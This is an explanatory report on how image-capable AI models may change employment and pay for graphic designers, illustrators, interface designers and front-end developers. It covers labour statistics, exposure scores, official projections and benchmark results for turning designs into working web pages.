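# How image-capable AI models affect jobs for designers and front-end developers

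## What designers and front-end developers do, and how automating a task changes employment

Multimodal AI models take in or produce more than one kind of data, such as text, images and code. A person can describe a poster and get a picture of it, ask for a different sky in a photograph, or upload a screenshot of a web page and get code that reproduces it. Graphic designers, illustrators, digital interface designers and front-end developers do these tasks for a living, and together they hold several hundred thousand jobs in the United States. Whether the models will reduce, raise or barely change that number is disputed, and much of the evidence is recent. The answer depends partly on how much of each job the models can do, and partly on how much more design and how many more websites buyers will want once both become cheaper.

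### Four occupations and their tasks

A graphic designer makes visual material for a commercial or promotional purpose, such as packaging, a logo or a shop display. O*NET OnLine's *Graphic Designers*, an entry in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists nineteen tasks. The designer confers with the client, researches the audience, sketches concepts, chooses the size and style of type, arranges pictures and copy on the page, reviews the layout and prepares the files for printing. The database also rates each task's importance to the job on a scale up to 100. Keying information into a computer to create layouts scores 93, generating new images with software 87, and conferring with clients 82. The list is partly out of date, since it still includes photographing layouts with a camera to make prints. The scores also measure importance rather than hours, so they can't be used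 to work out what share of a designer's week a machine could take over.

Illustrators draw pictures to commission for books, magazines, games or advertisements. They read the brief or manuscript, submit rough sketches, revise them at the client's request and deliver finished art, often under a licence that limits how the client may use it. The work overlaps with graphic design, and O*NET OnLine lists "technical illustrator" among the job titles that graphic designers hold.

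A digital interface designer decides how a website or app looks and how people move through it. Job advertisements call this role UX (user experience) designer, UI (user interface) designer or product designer. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics profile *Web Developers and Digital Designers*, these designers are responsible for colour, fonts, graphics and layout, and for making sure the result is usable and works across browsers and devices. Much of what they hand over is a mockup or prototype, which imitates the finished product closely enough for people to try it out.

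Front-end developers then build the part of the site or app that users see and use. They write it in languages such as HTML, which describes the structure of a page, and JavaScript, which makes the page respond to the user. They also add graphics and applications, such as a shop's checkout tool. Back-end developers build the underlying framework. These roles can overlap, and some people design and build an entire site.

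Current multimodal models attempt most of the production work in these four jobs. They generate and edit images, propose logos and layouts, draw charts and write copy. They produce mockups and clickable prototypes for interface designers. For front-end developers, they convert screenshots, sketches or design files into working web-page code (known as design-to-code) and look for errors in existing code. When they run as agents, carrying out many steps without a person directing each one, they attempt whole projects. They do less of the work with clients. A model can draft questions for a client or summarise research on an audience, but a person still has to find out what the client wants, settle disagreements about it and take responsibility for the result.

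### Numbers and pay in 2025

American statistics do not match these job titles exactly. Front-end developers are counted as "web developers", along with back-end developers and webmasters, though some are probably counted as software developers, a separate and better-paid category. Illustrators share a category with painters and sculptors.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 87,400 jobs for web developers in 2025, with median pay of $92,650 a year, and 132,700 jobs for web and digital interface designers, with median pay of $104,000. The lowest-paid tenth of interface designers earned less than $53,750, and the highest-paid tenth earned more than $201,550. Graphic designers are more numerous and earn much less. O*NET OnLine lists 265,900 jobs for them in 2024 and median pay of $62,960 in 2025.

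Other sources give a figure near 200,000 for graphic designers because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes two counts. One comes from a survey of employers and, according to the bureau's note on the estimates, excludes self-employed workers. The other is the basis for the bureau's ten-year projections. According to the bureau's *Employment Projections Data Overview*, it starts mainly from the employer survey and adds self-employed workers from a separate household survey, using a conversion table to distribute them among detailed occupations. The software company Adobe has compiled the May 2025 employer-survey figures for creative occupations, so the two counts can be compared.

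| Occupation | Jobs including the self-employed | Jobs in the employer survey, May 2025 | Median pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic designers | 265,900 (2024) | 197,830 | $62,960 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 132,700 (2025) | 113,330 | $104,000 |
| Web developers | 87,400 (2025) | about 72,000, by subtracting the self-employed | $92,650 |

The gap between the two counts is about 19,400 jobs for interface designers, close to the 13% of them who are self-employed. For graphic designers it is about 68,000, a quarter of the larger figure, although the two numbers are a year apart. The gap is proportionally far larger for art directors. *Art Director Job Outlook* (2026), from WageDex, a site that republishes the bureau's data, lists 140,200 of them on the wider count and 53,070 on the narrower one. Of the four groups, illustrators are probably the one the employer survey captures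 least fully, because so many of them freelance. The survey counts only 11,220 jobs in their whole category, which includes painters and sculptors.

All the pay figures also come from the employer survey, so they cover staff but not freelancers. Commissions for self-employed illustrators could collapse without changing the official median for fine artists, which was $55,490 in 2025. Both counts also measure jobs rather than people, so a person with two jobs can be counted twice.

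Pay among employed designers and artists diverged between 2015 and 2025. Adobe found that, after inflation, median pay rose 17.8% for interface designers but fell 1.2% for graphic designers and 12.1% for fine artists. The median interface designer earned 39% more than the median graphic designer in 2015 and 65% more in 2025. Capable image generators reached the public in 2022, seven years into that period, so AI is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

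### Task displacement, augmentation and job loss

Suppose an advertising agency employs five designers, and each spends one day a week cutting products out of their photographic backgrounds. The agency buys a tool that does this automatically. When a machine takes over a task that workers used to do, it is called task displacement. The tool frees five working days a week, the equivalent of one full-time designer, but nobody has lost a job yet. The agency may let one designer go, choose not to replace the next one who leaves, or use the extra days to take on more clients.

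Augmentation means using a tool that makes workers more productive while leaving them in charge of the task. For example, a designer might ask a model for twenty rough layouts, then pick two and rework them. The same software can displace workers from one task and augment their work on another.

Job loss in an occupation means a fall in the number of people it employs. This can happen without dismissals if employers stop hiring. Individual designers can also be dismissed while the occupation grows.

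A tool that augments designers can still reduce how many are employed. If it doubles what each designer produces and clients want no more design than before, half the designers are surplus, even if the other half remain in charge of the work. Conversely, an occupation can keep growing even when a machine completely takes over one of its tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) states more cautiously that new technology can change the mix of tasks in an occupation without affecting overall demand for it.

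Economists usually analyze such cases with the task framework, which *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews at length. A firm needs a set of tasks done and gives each one to whichever is cheaper, a worker or a machine. The two compete for any single task, but work on one task doesn't replace work on another, because the product needs all of them. A client can't use a finished logo, for example, until someone sends the file. When AI gets better or cheaper, firms give it more tasks, and workers lose those hours. Two forces can restore employment. Lower costs bring lower prices, and buyers may respond by purchasing more. The technology may also create new tasks, as smartphones did for app developers. The worst outcome for workers in this framework is what Daron Acemoglu and co-authors call "so-so automation", where the machine is only slightly better than the person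 it replaces. The firm still switches and displaces the worker, but the saving is too small to lower prices or bring in much new business.

### How demand decides the outcome

Let s be the share by which hours per unit of work fall, so that s = 0.4 means a website that took 100 hours now takes 60. If labour is the only cost and competition forces sellers to pass the whole saving on to buyers, the price falls by the same share, to (1 − s) times its old level.

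How much more people buy depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If e is the same at every price, the quantity bought changes by a factor of (1 − s)^(−e). Total hours of work equal the quantity multiplied by the hours per unit:

(1 − s)^(−e) × (1 − s) = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

If hours per worker stay constant, employment changes by the same factor. Suppose a group of studios builds 100 websites a year at 100 hours each, or 10,000 hours in all, and s is 0.4.

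| Elasticity of demand (e) | Websites sold | Hours per website | Total hours | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | 60 | about 7,750 | −23% |
| 1 | 167 | 60 | 10,000 | none |
| 1.5 | 215 | 60 | about 12,900 | +29% |

The technology is identical in all three rows. At an elasticity of 1, the extra sales create as many hours of work as the technology saves, so employment stays the same. Below 1 employment falls, above 1 it rises, and a bigger technical advance makes either change larger. Any forecast of how AI will affect designers' jobs therefore depends on an assumption about demand, even if it is unstated.

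An s of 0.4 is just above the range measured in experiments. Across many kinds of work, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found productivity gains of roughly 20 to 60% in controlled experiments and 15 to 30% in field experiments. If a gain means more output per hour, a 60% gain cuts the hours per unit by 37.5%, and a 25% gain cuts them by 20%. With s at 0.2, employment falls by 11% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises by 12% at 1.5. The right value of s for a whole design project today could be above or below the measured range. Over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, which may make the gains look too large, but most used GPT-based models that newer ones have since overtaken, which may make them look too small.

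The two simplifying assumptions also affect the result more than they seem to. Suppose labour makes up only half the price of a website, and the rest is hosting, licences and overheads that AI does not affect. A 40% saving in hours then lowers the price by only 20%. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 40% and employment falls by 16%, whereas the simple formula had sales rising by 115% and employment by 29%. The elasticity needed to keep employment steady rises from 1 to about 2.3. The arithmetic is the same if labour is the whole cost but the studio keeps half the saving as profit. In practice, an elasticity slightly above 1 is probably not enough to keep employment from falling.

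### What the model leaves out

The formula treats all hours as alike, but some tasks remain a bottleneck. Suppose the model saves 40 hours of coding on each website, leaving 60 hours of client meetings, design decisions and testing. At an elasticity of 1.5, total employment rises by 29%, but coding hours fall to zero and hours of other work more than double. If only experienced people can do the remaining work, there may not be enough of them. Projects then queue, prices stop falling, and the gains go to senior staff as higher pay, while juniors who would have started on the coding find fewer openings.

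Automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes over. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues adopt an argument from the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that a job's wage rises when a machine removes the less expert tasks, because fewer people can do the work that remains, and falls when the machine supplies the expertise, because more people can compete for the job. Resizing a banner for twelve screen formats is one of the less expert tasks, while a tool that gives an untrained person a competent layout supplies expertise. Designers may well face both kinds of automation at once.

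Buyers may also accept lower quality, whereas the formula assumes that they get the same product for less money. A café owner who used to pay an illustrator for a menu drawing may settle for a weaker picture that costs almost nothing, and a lower fee from the illustrator may not bring the commission back. If a quarter of demand disappears this way, the 29% gain at an elasticity of 1.5 becomes a loss of about 3%.

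Buyers can also do the work themselves. In its discussion of AI and web development, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects that better tools may let workers in other occupations handle basic web tasks. When a marketing manager builds a landing page in an afternoon, the number of web pages grows without adding work for web developers, and the manager's hours are counted under marketing. A boom in the number of images or websites is therefore weak evidence about the employment of people who make them professionally.

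The formula also leaves out the months or years in which displaced workers look for other work, retrain or accept lower pay, because it compares only the situation before the change with the situation after it. A freelancer may at first just have less work each week, which a count of jobs doesn't measure.

### Difference-in-differences

Because nobody can observe what would have happened to designers without AI, many studies on this subject estimate it using difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period.

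In an invented example, a freelance website lists 1,000 illustration jobs and 1,000 bookkeeping jobs a month before an image generator appears. A year later, it lists 800 illustration jobs and 950 bookkeeping jobs. The method treats the loss of 50 bookkeeping jobs as the effect of general causes, such as a weak economy or a rival website, and subtracts it from the loss of 200 illustration jobs. The estimated effect of the image generator is −200 − (−50) = −150 illustration jobs a month, or 15% of the original number.

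The estimate depends on the assumption, called parallel trends, that illustration would also have lost 50 jobs if the generator had never appeared. Researchers cannot prove this, but they can check whether employment in the two groups followed similar trends in the months or years beforehand. If illustration was already declining faster, the estimate wrongly attributes some of that earlier decline to the generator.

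The choice of comparison group can bias the estimate in either direction. If chatbots had caused the fall in bookkeeping, AI would have caused the full loss of 200 illustration jobs, and the method would understate the harm. If clients had used the money they saved on pictures to hire extra bookkeepers, the comparison group would have grown because of AI, and the method would overstate the harm. This problem is especially serious for research on language and image models, because they affect so many kinds of office work at once that an unaffected group is hard to find. The method most reliably measures how much worse one occupation has done than another, and an occupation can do worse than others while still growing.

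## Which jobs the exposure scores rank highest

Employment statistics show the effect of a technology only after it has happened. For an earlier indication, researchers measure an occupation's exposure, which is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, or that people already use AI for.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, sorts 831 American occupations into four groups, from low to very high. Web developers are in the very high group, which contains 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. Occupations with a very high rating can grow or shrink. The bureau expects employment of web developers to grow by nearly 4% by 2035 and that of customer service representatives, who are also in the group, to fall by 5%.

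### How an occupation gets its category

The bureau combined five existing measures and did not test any AI models. Three of the measures are theoretical, meaning that people or language models judged what AI could do, and two come from records of what people use AI for.

The oldest measure, by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, uses data from 2020. They asked survey respondents whether each of ten AI applications, such as translation or image recognition, was related to the abilities that jobs require. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues looked at tasks instead of abilities. They asked both human experts and the language model GPT-4 whether a large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, could at least halve the time a task takes. Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues applied the same test using an earlier model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

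O*NET OnLine lists nineteen tasks for graphic designers, which can illustrate the scoring with invented ratings. Suppose a language model alone could halve the time for four of them, such as writing copy and researching the audience, and software built around the model could do the same for nine more. The other six would take as long as before. The score is 21% (4/19) if only the first four tasks count, 68% if all thirteen count, and 45% if the nine software-dependent tasks get half weight. Eloundou and colleagues published all three versions, once from the human ratings and once from GPT-4's, so each occupation has six scores. Eisfeldt and colleagues used the half-weight version.

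The two measures of observed use come from AI companies. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory at Anthropic matched work-related conversations with the company's model, Claude, and requests that other software sent to it, to O*NET tasks. They counted a task only if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it as one that AI could speed up, so this measure is partly theoretical too. They gave more weight to tasks that users mostly handed over to Claude than to tasks that users mostly did with its help.

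Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft matched conversations with the Copilot assistant to broader work activities. Their score depends on how often the AI succeeded and how much of the activity it covered. They used 200,000 conversations from nine months of 2024, according to *Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Broady, Dunson and Barr.

Because the five measures use different scales, the Bureau of Labor Statistics replaces each score with a percentile rank, the share of occupations that scored lower on the same measure. It then takes the median, or middle value, of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two observed ranks, which is the same as their average. All the ranks in this example are invented.

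| Measure | Invented percentile rank |
|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 0.81 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.74 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | 0.69 |
| **Median of the theoretical measures** | **0.74** |
| Anthropic | 0.70 |
| Microsoft | 0.58 |
| **Median of the observed measures** | **0.64** |

The rank from Eloundou and colleagues' study is itself the median of the occupation's ranks on their six scores. If those ranks were 0.55, 0.62, 0.72, 0.76, 0.80 and 0.84, the bureau would use 0.74, the midpoint of the two middle values.

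Each occupation now has two coordinates, in this case 0.74 and 0.64. A clustering algorithm sorts the 831 occupations into the four categories by grouping those with similar coordinates, so an occupation's category depends partly on which others are near it. Some sources did not cover every occupation, so the bureau predicted the missing ranks from the other sources and the occupation's broad group. These predictions make up 211 of the 4,155 ranks and affect 75 occupations.

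A rank of 0.74 means that an occupation scored higher than 74% of the others, not that AI can do 74% of the work. If every score doubled, the ranks would stay the same.

### Images and bottlenecks

For designers, the main gap in these categories is that most of the bureau's sources cover language models and leave out image and video generation, as the bureau acknowledges. The ratings therefore mostly omit the technology that competes with illustrators. The theoretical measures also assume AI no more capable than what existed in mid-2023. The age of the ratings is the main problem for web developers, whose product is largely code.

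Felten, Raj and Seamans did include image generation among their ten applications, but it has little chance to affect the result. If they had measured image generation so well that the occupation in the table ranked 0.99 on their index instead of 0.81, the theoretical median would still be 0.74, because a median doesn't depend on how far the highest value lies above the middle one. The bureau's method keeps one outlying source from skewing the result, but for the same reason it can discard the only source that captures a real effect.

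The usage data have a similar gap, because the records of Claude and Copilot don't include pictures that a designer generates in Midjourney or Adobe Photoshop. When the records do contain a design task, they don't show who requested it. The bureau points out that neither source directly measures whether workers in a given occupation used AI. A request for a logo may come from a graphic designer who wants ideas, or from a shop owner who would otherwise have hired one. Both requests raise the measured exposure of graphic designers, although the first augments a designer's work and the second may mean that a designer lost a commission.

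Two other indices do more to capture image generation. In 2023 Felten, Raj and Seamans published a version of their index that isolates it from other kinds of AI. This version still scores occupations by the abilities they require, so one that requires a good eye for shapes can rank high even if it doesn't involve selling pictures. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, scores tasks. Its 2025 score for graphic and multimedia designers is 49%, up seven percentage points from 2023, according to Singulariki, a website that compiles exposure data. That places them above about 88% of the 427 occupations ranked. The rise is consistent with improvements in image generators over those two years, though the score doesn't separate their effect from that of language models. AI overlaps with only about half of designers' work, but that is enough to put them near the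 top because so many other jobs are physical.

Some scores depend heavily on how researchers word the question. For *US Job Market Visualizer*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used a language model to rate 342 occupations from 0 to 10. His instructions list graphic designers and software developers as examples of jobs that should score 8 or 9, so an 8 for graphic designers would mostly repeat the instructions. He also told the model to consider whether AI will make workers so productive that employers need fewer of them, which goes beyond exposure and requires an assumption about demand. Karpathy describes the map as a development tool, not a serious economic publication.

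All five of the bureau's sources also treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks and ignore bottlenecks. For example, two graphic designers could both have the invented score of 68%. One works in a print shop and spends nearly the whole day on the thirteen exposed tasks, so AI could let that designer serve almost twice as many customers. The other redesigns company brands and spends most of the day persuading committees to agree, so that designer could hardly take on another client even if the drawing went much faster. The print shop may need fewer designers or may attract more orders, while the branding studio changes little. An occupation-wide score can't distinguish the two designers, partly because it counts tasks without measuring how many hours each one takes.

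### Testing the scores against later employment

The best-known early attempt to rate whole occupations is a study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, first circulated in 2013. It used a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, and put 47% of American jobs at high risk (above 70%). Graphic designers scored 8.2%, according to New Bearings, a careers website. Frey and Osborne expected the need for creative work, social skills, and the perception and handling of objects to hold automation back. They underestimated how soon machines would make pictures, and within a decade image generators had weakened their argument about creative work, though that doesn't show how the generators affected designers' jobs.

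Broady and colleagues compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities and Microsoft's scores with American employment and pay from 2019 to 2024. They started with the 40 highest and 40 lowest occupations in Microsoft's ranking and could match about 70 of them to the older data. Neither group includes graphic designers. Employment grew by 4% over the five years in the occupations with the highest AI scores and fell by about 1% in those with the lowest. Broady and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped workers in the exposed jobs more than it replaced them in the short run.

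The paper is poor evidence that exposure is harmless, because most of the five-year period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. From 2022 to 2024, the paper's figures imply that employment grew by less than 2% in the high-scoring occupations and by nearly 6% in the low-scoring ones. Employment in the high-scoring group fell slightly in 2024. This doesn't show that AI slowed hiring, because many of the low-scoring jobs are manual and were still recovering from the pandemic.

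Frey and Osborne's probabilities did a little better at separating growing occupations from shrinking ones. Employment rose by an average of 8% in the low-risk occupations and fell by 6% in the moderate-risk ones and 3% in the high-risk ones. These averages count every occupation equally, regardless of size. The high-risk average would also be about −6% without one tiny occupation, people who model for fashion and advertising, which grew by 131%. Pay rose by more than 20% in all three groups, before adjusting for inflation.

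A Chicago Fed slide presentation treats web developers and digital interface designers as a single category. Frey and Osborne's method gives them a risk of 4.2%, while Microsoft's measure gives them a score of 35%, high enough for its top 40. Their employment rose by 28.3% between 2019 and 2024, and their pay by 27.6%. This growth is weak evidence that the older forecast was right and the AI score was wrong, because much of the period came before the AI tools. Some of the growth may also come from counting the same people under a different heading, because the official statistics were changing to a new occupational classification around 2019.

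The Bureau of Labor Statistics had also made an earlier, simpler selection in a 2024 report, which listed 18 occupations as related to AI, including graphic designers, according to Gizmodo. Employment in 17 of them, leaving out medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the healthcare industry, fell by 1.6% in the year to May 2025, while total American employment rose by 0.8%, the Daily Herald reported. This result is more worrying than the Chicago comparison and covers a more relevant year. However, customer service representatives alone lost 130,180 jobs, so the total is weak evidence about designers.

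Exposure has been more informative when researchers looked at particular workers within occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than augments workers, a distinction the bureau's four categories don't make.

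*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper published by the US Census Bureau, reports a similar pattern among new college graduates. For those in the most exposed fields of study, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Total employment in an occupation can stay almost unchanged for several years after employers stop hiring beginners, so the lack of a fall does not rule out an effect on beginners.

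Pay may also respond to AI before employment does. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), by the investment firm Apollo, uses Anthropic's usage measure in a difference-in-differences comparison of occupations. It finds weaker real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023 but no detectable effect on employment. It conservatively estimates the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or roughly $4,800 each. The method assumes that wages in more and less exposed occupations would otherwise have followed parallel trends, which is a demanding assumption for years when inflation and labour shortages affected office and manual jobs differently.

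### Official projections

Exposure scores don't include an estimate of demand, so they can't be used alone to forecast employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes separate ten-year projections. The figures for web developers and interface designers come from its August 2026 projections. Those for graphic designers come from the previous year's projections, as given in O*NET OnLine's *Wisconsin Employment Trends*, which also includes national figures.

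| Occupation | Period | Jobs at the start | Projected jobs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web developers | 2025–35 | 87,400 | 90,600 | +4% |
| Web and digital interface designers | 2025–35 | 132,700 | 140,800 | +6% |
| Graphic designers | 2024–34 | 265,900 | 271,500 | +2% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that total American employment will grow by 3.5% from 2025 to 2035. Employment would grow at about the same rate for web developers and somewhat faster for interface designers. The bureau expects online retail to raise demand for both, but says AI may slow the growth.

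The same sources also list job openings, which can make growth look larger than it is. The projection for graphic designers is about 20,000 openings a year but only 5,600 additional jobs over the decade, or 560 a year. Nearly all the openings would come from people retiring or changing occupation. If employers did not replace even a small share of those who leave, the projected growth would disappear even if no one were dismissed.

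The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in each industry, then estimates the share of it that each occupation will hold. It adjusts those shares when it has evidence of a lasting change. In the 2024–34 projections, for example, it lowered the share of computer programmers because software was automating their work, and raised that of software developers because more devices need software. It listed no such adjustment for web developers or interface designers, so their projected growth was based on past trends and the growth of the industries that employ them, with no explicit allowance for AI.

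Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics do study the technology that the exposure categories mostly omit. The bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* states that their research covered image and video generation as well as AI agents. Most of the resulting changes to the projections are in a few occupational groups, including computing and the arts and design. In its August 2026 release, the bureau also warns that generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in arts, design and media. But it makes these adjustments conservatively, where the evidence is convincing, and evidence about such a new technology tends to arrive late.

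The projections also assume that technology and productivity will advance at about their historical pace. If progress is much faster, the bureau writes, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results". The bureau doesn't simply put in a higher rate because the projections assume full employment. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, output would rise but the projected number of jobs would stay the same. Employment in particular occupations would change only if AI affected some industries more than others, and the bureau has no data from which to estimate those differences. This is a serious limitation for design and web development, because the tools that now generate pictures and web pages barely existed before 2022 and there is little history from which to extrapolate their effects. The 4% and 6% are best read as projections of what would happen if AI raised productivity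 at about the same pace as past technologies.

### What employers expect

Employers were more pessimistic about graphic designers. The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,000 employers in 55 countries for its *Future of Jobs Report 2025*. Graphic designer was the 11th fastest-declining job through 2030, while UI and UX designer was among the fastest-growing, according to Nossi College of Art's *Is Graphic Design Still a Good Career in 2026?*. The college argues that a job title can decline without the discipline declining. It has an interest in saying so because it teaches design, but the point is sound. A company may stop advertising for graphic designers and give the same work to people it calls brand or product designers.

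Both the survey and the American projections show interface designers doing better than graphic designers. They differ on whether the number of graphic designers will fall, partly because they measure different things. The survey records what employers in many countries expect over five years, including their guesses about AI. The projections cover one country over ten years and rely heavily on past trends. In the survey, managers who have just seen an impressive demonstration may overestimate how many designers they can do without, and those who plan to cut staff may not say so.

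The pay of the two kinds of designer has diverged since 2015, so employers may also be continuing a trend that AI is unlikely to fully explain. Nossi College also cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics comment that AI may reduce companies' need for freelance graphic designers. A company can stop buying freelance work from one month to the next without dismissing anyone, so a fall in demand could affect freelancers well before it affects employees.

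## Turning a design into a working web page

Researchers can directly test how well AI turns designs into code, whereas exposure scores and employers' forecasts depend on someone's judgement of what AI can do. They give a model a picture or description of a page, open the resulting code in a browser and check whether the page looks right and works. Current models usually produce a page that looks plausible and responds to clicks. But in a test published in November 2026, which asked for complete applications, about half of the applications failed at something essential.

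### How a model builds a page from a picture

Suppose a designer has drawn a booking page for a bicycle-hire shop, with a header, three price cards and a button. If the model gets a screenshot, it divides that grid of coloured dots into small patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and uses those numbers and the written instructions to produce code, one fragment at a time. The HTML describes the header, cards and button, and a second language, CSS, sets their colours, fonts and spacing. The model has to guess whatever the picture doesn't show, such as how the cards rearrange on a phone and what happens when a customer picks a date in the past.

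A design file holds more information than an image of the design. Figma, a program that many interface designers use, stores the text, colour, size and position of every element, so a model that can read the file doesn't have to estimate the 24-pixel gap between two cards. The file may also show that three cards are copies of one component, which a developer would write once and reuse. It rarely specifies how the page should respond if a user enters a date in the past.

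A coding agent then opens its page in a browser, takes a screenshot, compares it with the original, edits the code and repeats the cycle. *RefCraft* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 100 turns to build a page this way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 22 on average, and its score rose from 47.4 out of 100 for the first version to 52.1 for the last. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, improved from 30.7 to 37.1. Some of the gain may have come from other work the agents did along the way rather than from looking at the page.

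Agents can fix a page that won't run more easily than one that looks wrong, because they get an error message describing the fault. In *UI2App*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent these messages back to each model up to three times. Among the shopping sites built by GLM-4.6V, the weakest of the six models tested, the share that ran rose from 21% to 63%. A misplaced price card produces no error message, so the model has to detect it in the screenshot.

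### Measuring a visual match

In *Design2Code*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the first benchmark, or standard test, to use real web pages for this task. They started with about 128,000 pages, filtered them automatically to 14,000 and chose 484 by hand, many of them company sites, blogs and personal home pages. They replaced the photographs with placeholders and asked models to reproduce each page from a screenshot.

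Developers can code the same page in many ways, so Si and colleagues compared screenshots instead of code. They used software to find and match the blocks of text in both screenshots, then calculated five scores. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did best on all five.

| Measure | What it compares | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| Block match | Area of the paired blocks as a share of all blocks, including missing and invented ones | 93.0 |
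| Text | Characters that the paired blocks have in common | 98.2 |
| Position | How far each block has moved | 85.5 |
| Colour | How different the text colours look to a person | 84.1 |
| Overall appearance | Similarity of the whole pictures with the text masked, according to an image-recognition model | 90.4 |

The position score for a block is 1 minus the larger of its horizontal and vertical shifts, each measured as a fraction of the page's width or height. If a price card moves right by 10% of the page's width and down by 4% of the page's height, it scores 0.90. A shift of that size affects the average in the same way whether it occurs in a blog post, where a reader may not notice it, or in a price card, where it could make two cards overlap.

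Si and colleagues also showed people 100 pages generated by an earlier model, GPT-4V, next to the originals, and five people judged each pair. For 49% of the pairs, most raters thought the generated page could replace the original, and for 64%, most preferred its design. Si and colleagues suggest that raters preferred the generated designs because the model had learned from more modern ones. The originals were ordinary web pages without their photographs, so they set a modest standard. The raters judged only appearance and content, and no one checked whether a form could be submitted.

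In 2024, models gained little from reviewing their own work. When Si and colleagues showed GPT-4V its page beside the original and asked it to improve the page, its block-match score rose only from 87.6 to 88.8, and most other models didn't improve. The gains in *RefCraft* two years later were larger, but the two scoring systems aren't comparable.

### Pages that have to work

Newer benchmarks also test what happens when someone uses the page. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) covers 871 actions of five types, including clicking and typing. A fixed script can perform such actions, but it may fail on a good page if the search box is in an unexpected place. *Vision2Web* (2026) therefore uses an AI agent to operate the site, following a list of checks that experts wrote, and reports the share of checks the site passes.

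In *UI2App*, Chen and colleagues gave models 600 screenshots of 95 applications but no description of what the buttons should do. A model shown a shopping site had to infer that "Add to cart" should change the number on the cart icon and that the cart should keep its contents on the next page.

The interaction score gives one point for a simple effect, such as opening a menu, two for changing data, and three for keeping a change across pages. Suppose the screenshots imply one of each, worth six points in total. A model gets the menu and an editable list right, but its cart only partly works and loses its contents on the next page. Because the cart doesn't keep its contents, it counts as a two-point feature, and because it only partly works, it earns half of those points. The application therefore scores 4 out of 6, or 67 out of 100.

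None of the six models came near that average. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 36.8. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the pictures most closely but scored only 8.1 for interaction. The results also varied with the type of site.

| Type of site | Sonnet 4.6, visual match | Sonnet 4.6, interaction | Gemini 3.1 Pro, visual match | Gemini 3.1 Pro, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 71.6 | 57.3 | 75.7 | 13.7 |
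| Shopping | 71.9 | 36.7 | 72.2 | 10.2 |
| Administration | 71.4 | 21.3 | 73.0 | 4.9 |

Sonnet copied the look of an administration panel and a content site equally well, but built much less of the panel's behaviour. A client who judged by screenshots wouldn't see the difference. The test was harder than most real jobs, because developers can usually ask what a button is for. The models, which date from early 2026, also couldn't try out a running page.

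In *JoyFrontBench*, Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models detailed written briefs so that the models wouldn't have to guess what to build. They based the 100 briefs on interviews with more than 30 developers and data analysts at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. Five recent models, working as agents, had up to five hours for each application. On the 70 briefs in the main test, the models completed an average of 87.7% of each task, but only 51.5% of the applications passed every task essential to their purpose.

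The two figures are compatible because small failure rates compound. The models passed 80.2% of the essential tasks. If an application had three such tasks and failures were independent, the models would pass all three about 52% of the time (0.802³). One finance dashboard failed even though it averaged 90% across its tasks. When a user entered a negative amount, it showed a confirmation screen for a positive one, and it didn't update the budget after a valid transfer.

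Qiao and colleagues ran each brief three times with each model. On average, a model succeeded every time on 27% of the briefs, never on 25% and sometimes on 49%. With three attempts, a company would therefore get at least one working application for about 75% of the briefs, but someone would have to find out which ones worked. The success rates are approximate, since the AI judge agreed with human reviewers on only 83% of individual criteria. The test didn't include the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

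The agents were best at making buttons, scrolling and typing respond correctly, averaging 95%. Visual quality was their weakest area, at 70%. The scoring may explain part of that gap, because the judge compared the look of some pages with a reviewed reference version and gave only half marks for a tie.

### Working from examples

Designers tend to bring a developer a few examples and ask for the colours of one with the layout of another, and they seldom ask for an exact copy of an existing page. *RefCraft* contains 300 requests to adapt examples in this way, each with screenshots of one to five pages. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 52.1 out of 100. It scored 17.3 without the screenshots, so it was using them.

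Wang and colleagues deliberately made the score strict by rating each page on its individual requirements, its essential functions and its use of the examples, then counting only the lowest of the three. GPT-6 Astra averaged 94.9 for essential functions, so nearly all its pages worked, but it averaged 57.9 for using the examples. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, made a polished news timeline in a single column when the request was for two columns.

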